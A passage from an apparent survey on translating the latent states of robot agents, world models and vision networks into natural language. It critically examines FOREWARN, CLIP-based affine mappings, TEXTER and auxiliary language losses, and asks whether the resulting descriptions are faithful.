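3. A single linear layer multiplies each state by a matrix of learned weights. The result is a vector of the length that the language model uses for a *token*, a word or piece of a word.
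4. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open VLM from Meta, receives the 16 vectors and the task description and writes a narration, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".

The same model then receives all six narrations as text, along with the task description, and answers a multiple-choice question about which plan is best. The whole process takes 3.7 seconds, including 1.3 seconds for the narrations and 2.3 seconds for the choice.

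For each task, Wu and colleagues trained the world model on the 100 demonstrations and 250 recorded attempts by the policy, many of them failures, holding back 50 of these 350 trajectories for testing. They then froze the world model, wrote narrations by hand for stretches of the same trajectories, and used them to train the linear layer and fine-tune Llama. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of a network's own weights. These matrices had less than 0.3% as many parameters as Llama.

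The narrator receives neither the camera images nor the planned actions. This is an advantage over DILLO, whose descriptions could have come from the planned actions alone. FOREWARN's six candidates start from the same scene and share a task description, so systematic differences between their narrations must come from the predicted latent states. The narrations therefore aren't plausible glosses in the sense defined earlier, but it is less clear whether they match the future those states represent.

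### How often the narrations were right

Wu and colleagues compared FOREWARN with four alternatives on the cup task and on a task in which the robot picks up a bag of chips. They judged by hand whether each narration matched what the robot did. (The paper gives the number of test rollouts as 50 in one place and 30 per task in another.)

| Model | Input | Tuned on the narrations | Cup | Bag | Average |
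|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | Predicted latent states | Yes | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| FOREWARN, real future | Latent states encoded from later camera images | Yes | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Llama, no world model | Current images, actions as text | Yes | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Frames decoded from predicted states | No | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | Real camera frames | No | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

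The lowest scores may be no better than guessing. When Wu and colleagues compared ways of scoring the text, they sorted the cup narrations into grasps by the handle, grasps by the rim and failures. If these three outcomes were about equally common in the test, a random choice would be right a third of the time. FOREWARN's score of 0.82 also depends mostly on picking the right outcome from a short list, even though its narrations are free text. The experiments don't test whether it can report something the annotators never mentioned.

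FOREWARN was trained on narrations of these tasks, while GPT-4o had only a prompt that told it to watch the grip and not to hallucinate the point of contact, so the table doesn't prove that latent states are easier to narrate than decoded video. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning matters, and the results support this. They also say that aligning the VLM with the latent states lets it understand outcomes that it can't understand from reconstructed images, but they didn't run the experiment needed to show this, which is to tune the same Llama model on the same narrations with decoded frames as input.

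Comparing each model with itself is more informative. FOREWARN's score fell 3 points when it was given the predicted future instead of the real one, while GPT-4o's fell 17 when it was given decoded predictions instead of real frames. Both models depended on the same world model, so much of GPT-4o's drop probably came from the decoding. The world model's images are only 64 by 64 pixels, which is very coarse for seeing where a finger touches a cup.

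The version without a world model did train on the same narrations, so its 0.37 is better evidence that predicting the outcome separately helps. The input format may still explain part of the gap, since this version received the actions as text. The semantic world models of Berg and colleagues also answer questions about the future from the current image and a list of actions, but each action enters through its own learned projection. Planning with those answers raised average success from 14.4% to 81.6% on one set of simulated tasks and from 45.3% to 76.0% on another. A VLM can therefore learn to predict outcomes itself, given suitable input and enough simulated data, but this design has no separate predicted state for the text to describe.

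### Choosing a plan with and without words

For the steering tests, Wu and colleagues added a task in which the robot picks up a fork and puts it in a bowl. They first gave instructions that matched the training data, then new ones that favoured different behaviour:

- **Cup:** The first instruction was to serve a cup of water to a guest, which favours the handle. The new one warned that the handle was covered in oil, which favours the rim.
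- **Bag:** The robot first had to avoid crushing the chips, then to hold the bag as securely as possible.
- **Fork:** The first instruction was to keep the fork clean for eating. The new one was to maximise the area of contact, which favours gripping the fork by the tines.

Two of the alternatives use the predicted latent states but skip the narration. In one, the VLM outputs the numbers of the acceptable plans. In the other, a small classifier labels each plan a success or a failure. The table gives success rates, with the new instructions in the last three columns.

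| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new | Bag, new | Fork, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| FOREWARN | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| VLM that outputs plan numbers | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Classifier | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Llama, no world model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

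Under the familiar instructions, the classifier did as well as FOREWARN on all three tasks, so the predicted states contain enough information to choose well without being put into words. Narration helps when the instructions change. Wu and colleagues conclude that the VLM can apply its general knowledge to the outcomes only once they are in text.

The classifier's sharp drop in performance is weak evidence for that conclusion. Its only input is the latent states, and its labels came from the first instruction, so it could not take the oil into account. The VLM that outputs plan numbers is a fairer comparison because it receives the instruction. But it was trained on which plans were acceptable under the original task descriptions, which did little to make its output depend on the wording. A version tuned on many different instructions might have performed better.

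The model without a world model also chose between narrations but did little better than the policy alone, so FOREWARN's advantage probably depends on its narrations being accurate. The samples are small. Wu and colleagues report 20 trials for each figure, but their margins of error, such as ±0.13 on a success rate of 0.80, are what 10 trials would give.

These experiments also show that the text causes the robot's choice, which is rare among the translators covered so far. The second query receives the narrations and the task description but not the latent states, so if the narration of one plan changed from "handle" to "rim", the robot might well carry out a different plan. A person who reads the six narrations has the same information about the plans as the model that chooses between them.

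The narrations can explain why the robot chose the handle grasp over the other five candidates, but not why the policy produced those candidates or left out a better one. The policy proposed its plans from camera images and the arm's position, without using the narrations or the world model. A narration can also explain the choice correctly while misdescribing the plan. For example, if the narrator writes "handle" for a plan that ends at the rim, the robot may choose the plan because of that word.

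### The cup that fell over

On their project page, Wu and colleagues show a case in which the robot knocks the cup over although the world model had predicted a successful grasp by the handle. A narrator that faithfully described the predicted states would write that the robot grasps the handle, which the accuracy test would count as an error. The test would instead accept "the robot knocks over the cup", which contradicts the prediction. The scores in the narration table are based on comparing the text with what happened, so they can't distinguish a faithful narrator from one that corrects the world model's mistakes.

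FOREWARN's training could produce either kind. The annotators described what the cameras had recorded, not what the world model had predicted. The world model had trained on the same trajectories, so its predictions probably matched the recordings in most cases. Where they differed, training pushed the narrator to correct the prediction, as true labels would in the vault example. It might do this using the arm's path, which the predicted states presumably contain. If it learned that a low approach usually tips the cup, it could report a fall even when the later predicted states represent a cup held firmly in the gripper.

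The system's error breakdown hints that something like this may have happened. Wu and colleagues tested FOREWARN as a failure detector by having it narrate a single plan and then judge whether the plan would fail. In what appear to be the same 20 rollouts of the cup task, the world model was right 16 times and the narrations 18 times. At least two narrations therefore matched what happened even though the world model's prediction was wrong. On the bag task, the world model was right 15 times and the narrations 14.

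The narration table fits the same pattern. Giving the narrator the real future instead of the predicted one improved accuracy by only 5 points on the cup task and 2 on the bag task. The gain should be much larger if the world model is wrong about a fifth of the time and the narrator only reports its predictions. Wu and colleagues nevertheless name the world model's imprecise predictions as the main cause of the system's failures.

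A more favourable explanation is that the narration was faithful and the decoder was wrong. Wu and colleagues probably judged the imagined futures by looking at decoded frames. If the latent state correctly represented a fall and the decoder drew the cup upright, they would have blamed the world model for the decoder's error. The narrator may also have been right by chance, since there are only a few outcomes to choose from. Two rollouts are far too few to decide between these explanations.

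A test that could settle this question would use only rollouts that the world model predicted wrongly. At the error rates above, the 50 held-out trajectories for each task would include about ten of these, so the experimenters would need to collect more. Difficult grasps would be a good source, because the baseline models in *DreamTrue* were most prone to predicting false successes where policies rarely succeeded.

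The experimenters would then need to find out what the world model had predicted without relying on the narrator. People who hadn't seen the real outcome could describe the decoded frames. The decoder can mislead them, so a small probe could also read the positions of the cup and gripper from the latent states. When the descriptions and the probe agreed but differed from the real outcome, the experimenters would check whether the narration described the predicted outcome or the real one.

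A narrator that corrects the world model would be more useful for choosing a plan, because the robot would be less likely to knock over the cup. But it would also hide the mistaken prediction from an engineer, as in the earlier example of the wet handle.

### Later systems

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which shares two authors with FOREWARN, returns to captioning decoded frames. It keeps DreamerV3 but replaces the tuned Llama narrator with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, chosen for its ability to summarise video. The paper doesn't compare Gemini's narrations with those of a model that reads latent states, so it is unclear whether FOREWARN's linear layer would still have an advantage over a current VLM that captions decoded frames.

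They mainly worry that the model will choose too confidently. They add the option "none of the above" and use conformal prediction, a method that sets a confidence threshold from labelled examples, to decide which options to keep. If one plan is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the user a question, and if only "none of the above" is left, it asks for help with the movement. In a task where a cup goes into one of two bins, a version that always used its first choice carried out a plan that failed in 40% of trials with ambiguous instructions. Adding the threshold and the questions reduced this to 10%.

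Yuan and colleagues prove that the options kept will include every correct one with at least a chosen probability, which they set at 85%. The proof assumes that the narrations "faithfully represent the outcomes of actions", meaning that they are true of what will happen. They acknowledge that this requires a correct world model as well as correct, complete narrations. The guarantee would not hold if a narrator accurately reported a mistaken prediction. The 85% therefore covers errors in choosing between narrations, but not errors in the narrations.

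In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reverse the order of text and action. Their robot model writes a plan in words before it moves, then the system simulates several action sequences and a VLM picks the one whose outcome best matches the plan. This raised success by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combine learned skills in new ways. They describe this as making the model's reasoning faithful, but the method chooses actions to fit the text and doesn't test whether the text reflects anything in the model's latent state. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) decodes imagined rollouts into images and scores them with a model that takes the instruction into account, so a person can look at the images but gets no explanation in words.

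Researchers have also connected language models to latent states outside robotics. *LLM-Integrated Bayesian State Space Models for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) uses a linear layer much like FOREWARN's to generate text from a forecasting model's state. In *The Mouth is Not the Brain*, Niimi (2026) goes further by testing whether the text follows changes in the state. Niimi's world model is a small network that has learned which brands, prices and ratings go together in smartphone reviews. A trained adapter turns the network's state into 16 vectors, and GPT-2, an early language model kept frozen, writes a review from them.

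Niimi changed one input to the world model at a time and measured the sentiment of the resulting reviews on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the rating from 5 to 1 lowered the average from 0.845 to −0.005, while changing the price or the brand changed the average by less than 0.02. The reviews' tone therefore depends on the rating the world model receives. Niimi didn't measure whether the text named the right brand or price, and GPT-2's prompt already contained the product's name and price in words.

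A similar test of FOREWARN would change where the gripper ends up in the predicted states, leave the arm's approach unchanged, and record whether the description changed from "handle" to "rim". This would be harder than changing a rating, because nobody knows which of the 544 numbers to change.

*Orca* (2026), a world model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, produces text without an adapter. Its designers built it from a pretrained VLM and trained it to predict the latent states of future video frames, partly from written descriptions of events, and to answer questions about video. They can therefore read text from the frozen network through its existing output layer. Text may be easier to obtain this way, but Orca's states have been tied to language from the start, so its success shows little about translating states that never had that connection.

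## Mapping agent and vision features into a shared image-text space

FOREWARN needed people to write narrations of the robot's attempts before it could describe a latent state in words. Mapping latent vectors into a shared image-text space such as CLIP's avoids this work, because CLIP has already learned from a large collection of captioned images how pictures and sentences correspond. Most of the evidence that this mapping works comes from image classifiers. Agents mainly use such spaces to turn instructions into goals, not to produce descriptions.

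### How CLIP places pictures and sentences together

CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector of length 1, called an *embedding*. CLIP measures the similarity of an image and a sentence by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

As Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mind the Gap*, CLIP trains on batches of pictures with their captions. Let a_ij be the similarity between picture i and caption j. The probability of matching picture i to its own caption is

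P_i = exp(a_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(a_ij / τ)

Training adjusts both networks to raise this probability and the corresponding probability of picking the right picture for a caption. The number τ, called the *temperature*, ended up at 0.01 in CLIP, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. If the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.28, the right one is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Training thus pushes a caption to be closer to its picture than other captions are, but doesn't require the similarity itself to be high.

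### Fitting a map to CLIP

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connect CLIP to vision networks that have never trained on text. They pass photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, through both CLIP and the other network. If f(x) is the other network's feature vector for picture x and c(x) is CLIP's embedding of it, they choose a matrix W and a vector b that minimise the average of

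‖W f(x) + b − c(x)‖²

This is ordinary least-squares regression, and Wf(x) + b is called an *affine map*. Fitting it requires no captions, because CLIP already embeds images and sentences in the same space. Moayeri and colleagues chose such a simple map because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features. An affine map also reduces the attribution problem, since it can't learn much about mugs by itself.

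Suppose that both spaces have only two dimensions and that there are four pictures to fit. (The numbers are invented, and the embeddings don't have length 1, to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Picture | Features f(x) | CLIP's embedding c(x) | Output of the fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.9) |
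| D | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.3) |

1. Least squares gives 0.2 + 0.6·f₂ for the first coordinate and 0.9 − 0.6·f₁ for the second. The second fits exactly. The first is off by 0.1 for every picture, and no affine map does better overall. Its R², the share of the variation that the map accounts for, is 0.9.
2. A new picture has the features (0.5, 1). The map turns them into (0.8, 0.6).
3. The list of candidate sentences contains "a mug with a handle" at (0.96, 0.28), "a glass" at (0.28, 0.96) and "a spoon" at (0, 1). Their cosine similarities to (0.8, 0.6) are 0.94, 0.80 and 0.60.
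4. The description is therefore "a mug with a handle".

With real networks, R² was above 0.6 in many cases, so the mapping could still miss up to 40% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. To test whether the mapped features were still useful, Moayeri and colleagues classified pictures by comparing these features with the embeddings of category names. On a test with 17 broad categories, networks trained on unlabelled pictures reached 85% accuracy. Most of the networks also recognised colours better than the CLIP model that supplied the text embeddings, but most did only slightly better than chance on digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that these networks don't encode what distinguishes one digit from another because it doesn't help with understanding ImageNet photographs. If so, a faithful translation should score poorly on digits, though CLIP itself also did poorly on them.

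They also built a classifier whose only inputs were a picture's similarities to 28 phrases naming attributes. It reached 93.8%, compared with 94.5% for a classifier given the true attributes. An explanation in terms of the 28 scores would be faithful to this new classifier, but not necessarily to the network that supplied the features. The scores also match the attributes they are named after only roughly, with an average AUROC of 0.8 for detecting them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the new classifier did almost as well as the one given the true attributes, it is probably using information in the scores beyond the named attributes.

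Moayeri and colleagues generated words without a list of candidates by passing mapped vectors to ZeroCap, a program that uses a CLIP embedding to steer the language model GPT-2. They took the vectors that three classifiers use to recognise each ImageNet class and decoded each vector into one word. Paid annotators who saw pictures from the class judged the word relevant in 92 to 95% of cases. This test is lenient, since "animal" would presumably count as relevant to squirrels. A single word about a class also conveys much less than a sentence about a situation.

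### A linear layer into a language model

A linear map can also feed features directly into a language model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used captioned images to train a single linear layer to turn an image encoder's output into input vectors for GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They kept the encoder and the language model frozen, so only the linear layer was trained. FOREWARN has a similar layer but also fine-tunes its language model.

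One study compared encoders trained on different amounts of language. In one test, the system captioned photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and a caption counted as correct if it named the right one. For wrong answers, the study counted how many of 85 listed properties, such as claws or stripes, the real animal shared with the animal the system most often mistook it for.

| Image encoder | Language in its training | Named the animal | Properties shared when wrong |
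|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full captions | 59% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Names of classes | 43% | 68% |
| BEIT | None | 13% | 62% |
| Untrained network | None | 0.4% | |

BEIT learned by predicting hidden parts of pictures. Its features convey roughly what sort of animal is present, but usually not which one, so a squirrel might be described as a rabbit. When answering questions about pictures after four examples, the system with BEIT was right 31.7% of the time, compared with 37.0% for the language model without any picture. Training BEIT further to classify images raised its captioning score on one benchmark from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. Merullo and colleagues also trained probes on the encoders and found that BEIT typically encodes fine distinctions less well than the other two, so the linear layer isn't the only cause of the missing detail.

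This problem could also arise when translating a world model. DreamerV3 learns to predict images and rewards, not to sort objects by the words people use for them, so its latent states may well resemble BEIT's features in this respect. A translator could then correctly convey that the gripper is near something small and round, but the language model could add a specific noun that may be wrong.

Merullo and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call "LM runoff". If the language model recognises a beach, it may mention someone building a sandcastle because those words often follow. They consider the problem very limited in scope, since their results show that some information about the picture reaches the language model. It is more serious for someone inspecting an agent, because the model may confabulate a sandcastle that isn't in the picture or correctly guess one that the encoder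 missed.

### GenRL runs from words to latent states

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) links a shared space to an agent's world model. A user describes a behaviour, such as running, and a simulated body learns to perform it. The shared space comes from InternVideo2, a pretrained model that embeds sentences and eight-frame video clips. A network called the *connector* predicts a matching sequence of latent states from one of these embeddings. A stop-gradient keeps the connector's training from changing the world model. The policy then trains in imagined rollouts, with reward for reaching states like the predicted ones.

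GenRL maps words to latent states, the reverse of translating an agent's states into language. The mapping still helps people understand the system, because a user can decode the predicted states into pictures and see how GenRL interpreted an instruction before training a policy on it.

The connector learns only from video embeddings, because nobody has captioned the agent's recordings. In use, however, it receives sentence embeddings, which lie in a different part of the space. For 5,000 pictures and their captions, Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the average CLIP image embedding and the average caption embedding, which is large for vectors of length 1. They found the same separation in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences, and named it the *modality gap*.

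Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to the networks' random starting points, which place the two sets of embeddings in separate narrow cones, and to training, which then keeps them apart. Later experiments suggest that training itself causes the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case with no differences in starting point or data type, and the gap was still there at the end. Mager, Nassar and Hansen's *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on differently altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings began in the same place and separated immediately. Mager and colleagues argue that moving all of one encoder's outputs away from the other's is an easy way to push mismatched pairs apart. When they also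 compared pictures with pictures and captions with captions during training, the gap shrank.

A gap like this has little effect on which sentence is nearest to a picture. If every sentence embedding shifts by the same amount, the picture's similarity to each changes about equally, so the sentences stay in roughly the same order. The shift matters when a network is trained on one kind of embedding and then receives the other, as with GenRL's connector.

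Mazzaglia and colleagues therefore add an *aligner*, a network that moves sentence embeddings towards the video embeddings. They lack captioned video to train it on, so they add random noise to video embeddings and train the aligner to recover the originals. This assumes that a sentence's embedding lies about as close to the matching video's embedding as the noisy versions do. Random noise only crudely approximates the systematic shift between sentence and video embeddings, and they still list this gap among the system's limitations.

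On 14 tasks that the training recordings covered, GenRL averaged 0.80, where 0 is a random policy and 1 an expert. Mazzaglia and colleagues compared it with a system containing a "reversed connector", which predicts the shared embedding from latent states, the direction a translator needs. A policy rewarded for the similarity between that predicted embedding and the instruction's averaged 0.70. As with the policies rewarded through Somniloquy's translations, this success means that the reversed connector extracts something about behaviour from the latent states. When an image-language model replaced the video model, the average fell to 0.30, and the score for making a two-legged walker run fell from 0.70 to 0.05, presumably because speed is hard to judge from one frame. Mazzaglia and colleagues didn't use the reversed connector to produce descriptions, though one could rank sentences by their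 similarity to its output.

### Predicting inside a space that already has language

A connector is unnecessary if the world model makes its predictions inside the shared space from the start. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) build on Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a model trained to find videos that match a text. Its frozen encoder turns a video clip into a detailed grid of vectors, and a frozen readout condenses the grid into a single embedding that can be compared with text. Only the predictor between them learns:

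1. A renderer draws the robot arm as it would move under a candidate plan, against a black background.
2. The encoder processes these drawings together with the current camera image.
3. The predictor estimates what the encoder would have produced for the real future video.
4. The readout condenses the prediction, and the planner computes its cosine similarity to the instruction.
5. The robot carries out the plan with the highest similarity.

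Training requires recorded video and actions but no text. In the main simulated test, the robot must put the right cube in the right place, and understanding the instructions may require general knowledge about animals, food or landmarks. The planner chooses among 12 movements. It solved 87% of 288 tasks with new instructions and pictures, while ten robot policies fine-tuned on the same demonstrations averaged 22%. On a real arm, it succeeded in 55 of 60 attempts to pick up or place an object.

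In variations on this test, the planner solved 93% of the tasks when given the true future video instead of the prediction, so prediction errors lowered its score only slightly. Without the predictor, it solved 9%. With a predictor trained to output only the final condensed embedding, it solved 61%, although this version did as well as the full one on the training tasks. A version that predicted ordinary video frames and then encoded them solved 17%. Predicting frames first therefore seems to hurt performance a lot here, though the video model may also have contributed to the low score.

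A shared space alone is also not enough. Even with the true future video, a smaller model from the same family solved only 33% of the tasks, and a CLIP-style video encoder solved none. Describing robot behaviour by finding the nearest sentence in the CLIP-style encoder's space would probably be useless.

In this system, the robot chooses a plan based on the similarity between the predicted future and the user's instruction. The system doesn't produce descriptions, but one could get them by ranking other sentences against the predicted future. "The arm passes over the plate" might score highly for the chosen plan and be true of the prediction, but it would have played no part in the choice, because the planner only uses the similarity to the instruction. As with Orca, the approach also doesn't carry over to an existing agent like DreamerV3.

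### What a nearby sentence leaves open

The translator, like the one with a phrase list in *Translating Neuralese*, can only return an entry on its list, however poor the match. In the worked example, removing "a mug with a handle" makes "a glass" the nearest sentence, at 0.80. When Moayeri and colleagues searched for pictures matching a phrase, they kept those whose similarity to it was at least three standard deviations above average. A similar threshold for sentences would help the translator, which could then return nothing when none qualified.

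A phrase's high score may also have little to do with its meaning. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) examines a technique that improves CLIP's classifications by adding descriptive details written by a language model to class names. Across eight benchmarks, average accuracy was 58.56% with these details and 58.57% with random words or characters. The benefit probably came from averaging over several versions of the text. Similarly, "with a handle" could appear in the highest-scoring sentence without having raised its score. Replacing those words with nonsense and recomputing the score would be an easy check.

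A longer list of candidates would let the translator report more, but CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, as Moayeri and colleagues note. "No spoon in the mug" may therefore score almost the same as "a spoon in the mug".

The most serious objection is that the affine map learns to predict what CLIP represents, whether or not the other network represents it too, because its training target is CLIP's embedding of the picture. For example, the encoder described earlier reduces every mug to a plain cylinder. If nearly all the mugs in the training photographs have visible handles, least squares will map that cylinder close to CLIP's average embedding of a mug with a handle, and the translator will report a handle. Training on labels from a simulator or human annotators causes the same problem.

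An agent's memory also makes this mapping harder. When Das and colleagues' agent faces a bare wall, its latent state may still contain information about the red chair behind the agent. A map fitted to CLIP's embedding of the current camera image would learn to discard that information and keep only what describes the wall.

A good fit also doesn't show that the two networks work alike. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained a small linear layer to join the first part of one network to the last part of another. The first network had been trained only on patches of plain colour, and the second to recognise grey digits. The combined network sorted colour patches with 100% accuracy. Even clusters of random numbers worked in place of the first network. However, Smith and colleagues trained the joining layer only to get the right final answers, whereas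 Moayeri and colleagues' map has to reproduce CLIP's embeddings, which is much harder to do by accident. The criticism applies more directly to Merullo and colleagues' linear layer, which was also trained on errors in the final output.

Matching the features themselves can still mislead. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) give a small numerical example in which an affine map seems to align two functions perfectly on the available inputs. Adding other inputs that the first function maps to the same output shows that the two functions differ. For real networks, they make such inputs by adjusting random noise until the first network's features for it almost match those for a real picture.

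An experimenter could use this technique to test a translator by looking for two pictures, one with a handle and one without, that give the agent's encoder the same features. The affine map must then assign both pictures the same sentence. If that sentence mentions a handle, the mention came from the map or the list, not from the latent state.

### TEXTER describes only what the decision used

Even if the mapped features contain only what the network represents, the nearest sentence may describe something irrelevant to its decision. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) give the example of a classifier that recognises a cat in a room. Text-To-Concept explains the answer with "cushions", because cushions take up much of the picture. Their own method, TEXTER, gives "whisker spots". It works as follows:

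1. It estimates how much each number in the classifier's features contributed to the score for "cat". To do this, it raises the features from zero to their actual values in 100 small steps and adds up the effects on the score.
2. It takes the six largest contributors and generates an artificial picture, the *concept image*, that activates them strongly.
3. It passes the concept image through the classifier and maps the resulting features to CLIP with the same kind of affine map that Moayeri and colleagues used.
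4. It compares the result with about 130 short phrases. A language model that knows the predicted class writes 100 of them, and a VLM that also has the photograph writes 30.

For transformers, TEXTER first uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits the features into a much larger set, of which only a few are active at a time. This step raised the rate at which a vision transformer gave the concept image the same label as the original photograph from 11% to 99%. The concept images therefore preserve enough to reproduce the classifier's answer, although other features of the photograph could also have contributed to the photograph's label.

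Yamauchi and colleagues report that TEXTER's phrases fit the concept images better than Text-To-Concept's do. This is weak evidence for TEXTER, because it selects its phrases to fit those same images. When the researchers compared the phrases with the original photographs, Text-To-Concept's fit better.

A more independent test uses another model to find the part of the photograph that each phrase refers to. The experimenters add those parts to a blank image, or remove them from the photograph, and track the classifier's score for its original answer. If the explanation is good, the score should be high when the parts are added and low when they are removed.

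| Classifier | Phrases | Adding (higher is better) | Removing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Random | 0.469 | 0.278 |
| | Text-To-Concept | 0.476 | 0.274 |
| | TEXTER | 0.508 | 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| | Text-To-Concept | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| | TEXTER | 0.490 | 0.280 |
| Vision transformer | Random | 0.384 | 0.292 |
| | Text-To-Concept | 0.390 | 0.292 |
| | TEXTER | 0.405 | 0.270 |

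TEXTER came first for all five classifiers tested, including two not shown here, but its lead was small. Text-To-Concept did about as well as phrases drawn at random from the same list, so its nearest phrases don't seem to identify what the classifier relied on. The random phrases are a stronger baseline than they sound, because they were all written to describe the predicted classes.

The test can't separate phrases that refer to the same region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern". Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their other measures don't directly capture whether the classifier used the evidence described. Their list of phrases is also a problem, because the language model writes most of it knowing that the answer was "cat", so almost any phrase TEXTER picks will sound like a good reason for that answer. If the classifier had relied on the cushions, "cushions" might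 appear on the list only because the VLM happened to mention them.

TEXTER has only explained image classifiers so far. For a robot, one might trace the score of a chosen plan back to the numbers in the latent state that contributed to it, then translate only those. This would best suit planners that score imagined futures, since that score plays the same role as the classifier's score for "cat". But TEXTER creates its concept images by optimising a single picture, so the method would need to be extended to states that depend on memory or on a sequence of actions.

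## Training agents and world models to predict language

Most of the translators described so far leave the agent as they find it. A designer can instead make text one of the agent's own outputs and train it together with the agent's behaviour. The agent then has a *language head*, a small network that turns the latent state z into words, next to the policy that turns the same z into actions. Training minimises a sum of two errors:

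total loss = L_policy + λ · L_language

L_policy falls as the agent earns more reward. L_language adds −ln p for each word the head should have produced, where p is the probability the head gave that word. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one of 0.9 adds 0.11. λ sets the weight of L_language.

Training can lower the language error by improving the head or by changing z so that it contains the information the head needs. The stop-gradient in Das and colleagues' experiment prevented the second. Without a stop-gradient, the language error is an *auxiliary loss*, an extra training target that reshapes the latent state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when rewards are rare, extra predictions let the agent learn more from the same experience. But in *Wiring Matters* (2026), a robot policy largely stopped following instructions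 when the error from an auxiliary head, which predicted how the robot could act on objects, flowed back into its main network.

### Explanations that changed what the agent looked for

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents to pick the odd one out of four objects in a room. The objects vary in colour, texture, position, and either shape (in a two-dimensional world) or size (in a three-dimensional one). In one room, three objects are purple and one is green, while two are pentagons and two are triangles. The agent earns a reward for choosing the green object. Because the irrelevant features come in pairs, the agent has to compare all four objects to find the unique one.

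During training, the environment generates sentences for the head to predict. When the agent is next to an object, the sentence lists the object's features, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chooses, the sentence explains the result, as in "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent never receives these sentences as input and doesn't need them in tests. In the main experiments, λ was only 0.033.

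Agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time in two dimensions and 92.7% in three. Without explanations, the figures were 61.9% and 29.5%, and a random choice would be right 25% of the time. In two dimensions, agents trained without explanations had learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but hardly ever shape or texture.

Lampinen and colleagues used several controls to test what the explanations contributed. Sentences chosen at random, regardless of the room, were useless. Sentences that were true of the room but ignored the agent's behaviour made learning much slower than the full explanations did. Giving the agent the explanations as input didn't help, and neither did training it to redraw the image, although an image contains far more information than a sentence. When only position and colour could matter, agents learned just as fast without explanations.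 *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) similarly finds that a loss on the environment's true hidden state adds almost nothing where reward already teaches the agent that state, but adds more where it doesn't.

In the most informative experiment on faithfulness, the winning object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any one of these features. The explanations mentioned only one of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The table shows how often agents chose the object that was unique in the given feature.

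| Feature | Agents without explanations | Agents trained to explain that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Every group received the same rewards and only the sentences differed, so the sentences must have changed what the agents relied on. Few other systems in this field have such direct evidence linking text to behaviour.

But this is evidence about the effect of training, not about any particular sentence. An agent trained to explain only texture has never learned to give another reason. In the 13.8% of tests where it didn't choose the object with the unique texture, any explanation it produced would probably still have named a texture. The sentences about results are also weak as reports of reasons, because the environment generates them after the choice from the rules of the task. An agent that picks the striped triangle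 by luck has to predict the same "Correct because" sentence as one that noticed the stripes. It can get the word "Correct" from the reward, which is one of its inputs. Lampinen and colleagues wanted the sentences to improve learning and didn't evaluate them as accounts of why the agent acted.

In a harder task, agents trained with explanations learned to experiment. Only one feature mattered in each episode, and the agent had three trials to find out which one, using a wand that could change one object's colour, shape or texture. The fourth trial was worth ten times as much as each of the others. The explanations named the relevant feature only during training, so in the test the agents had to discover it with the wand. Agents trained with explanations succeeded in 90.5% of the hardest episodes, compared with 24.6% for agents trained without them.

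### A trace of the agent's situation

In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) train an agent to predict a longer text at every step. They say the output of their method, STRAT, gives "a readable account of agent beliefs" with no extra overhead.

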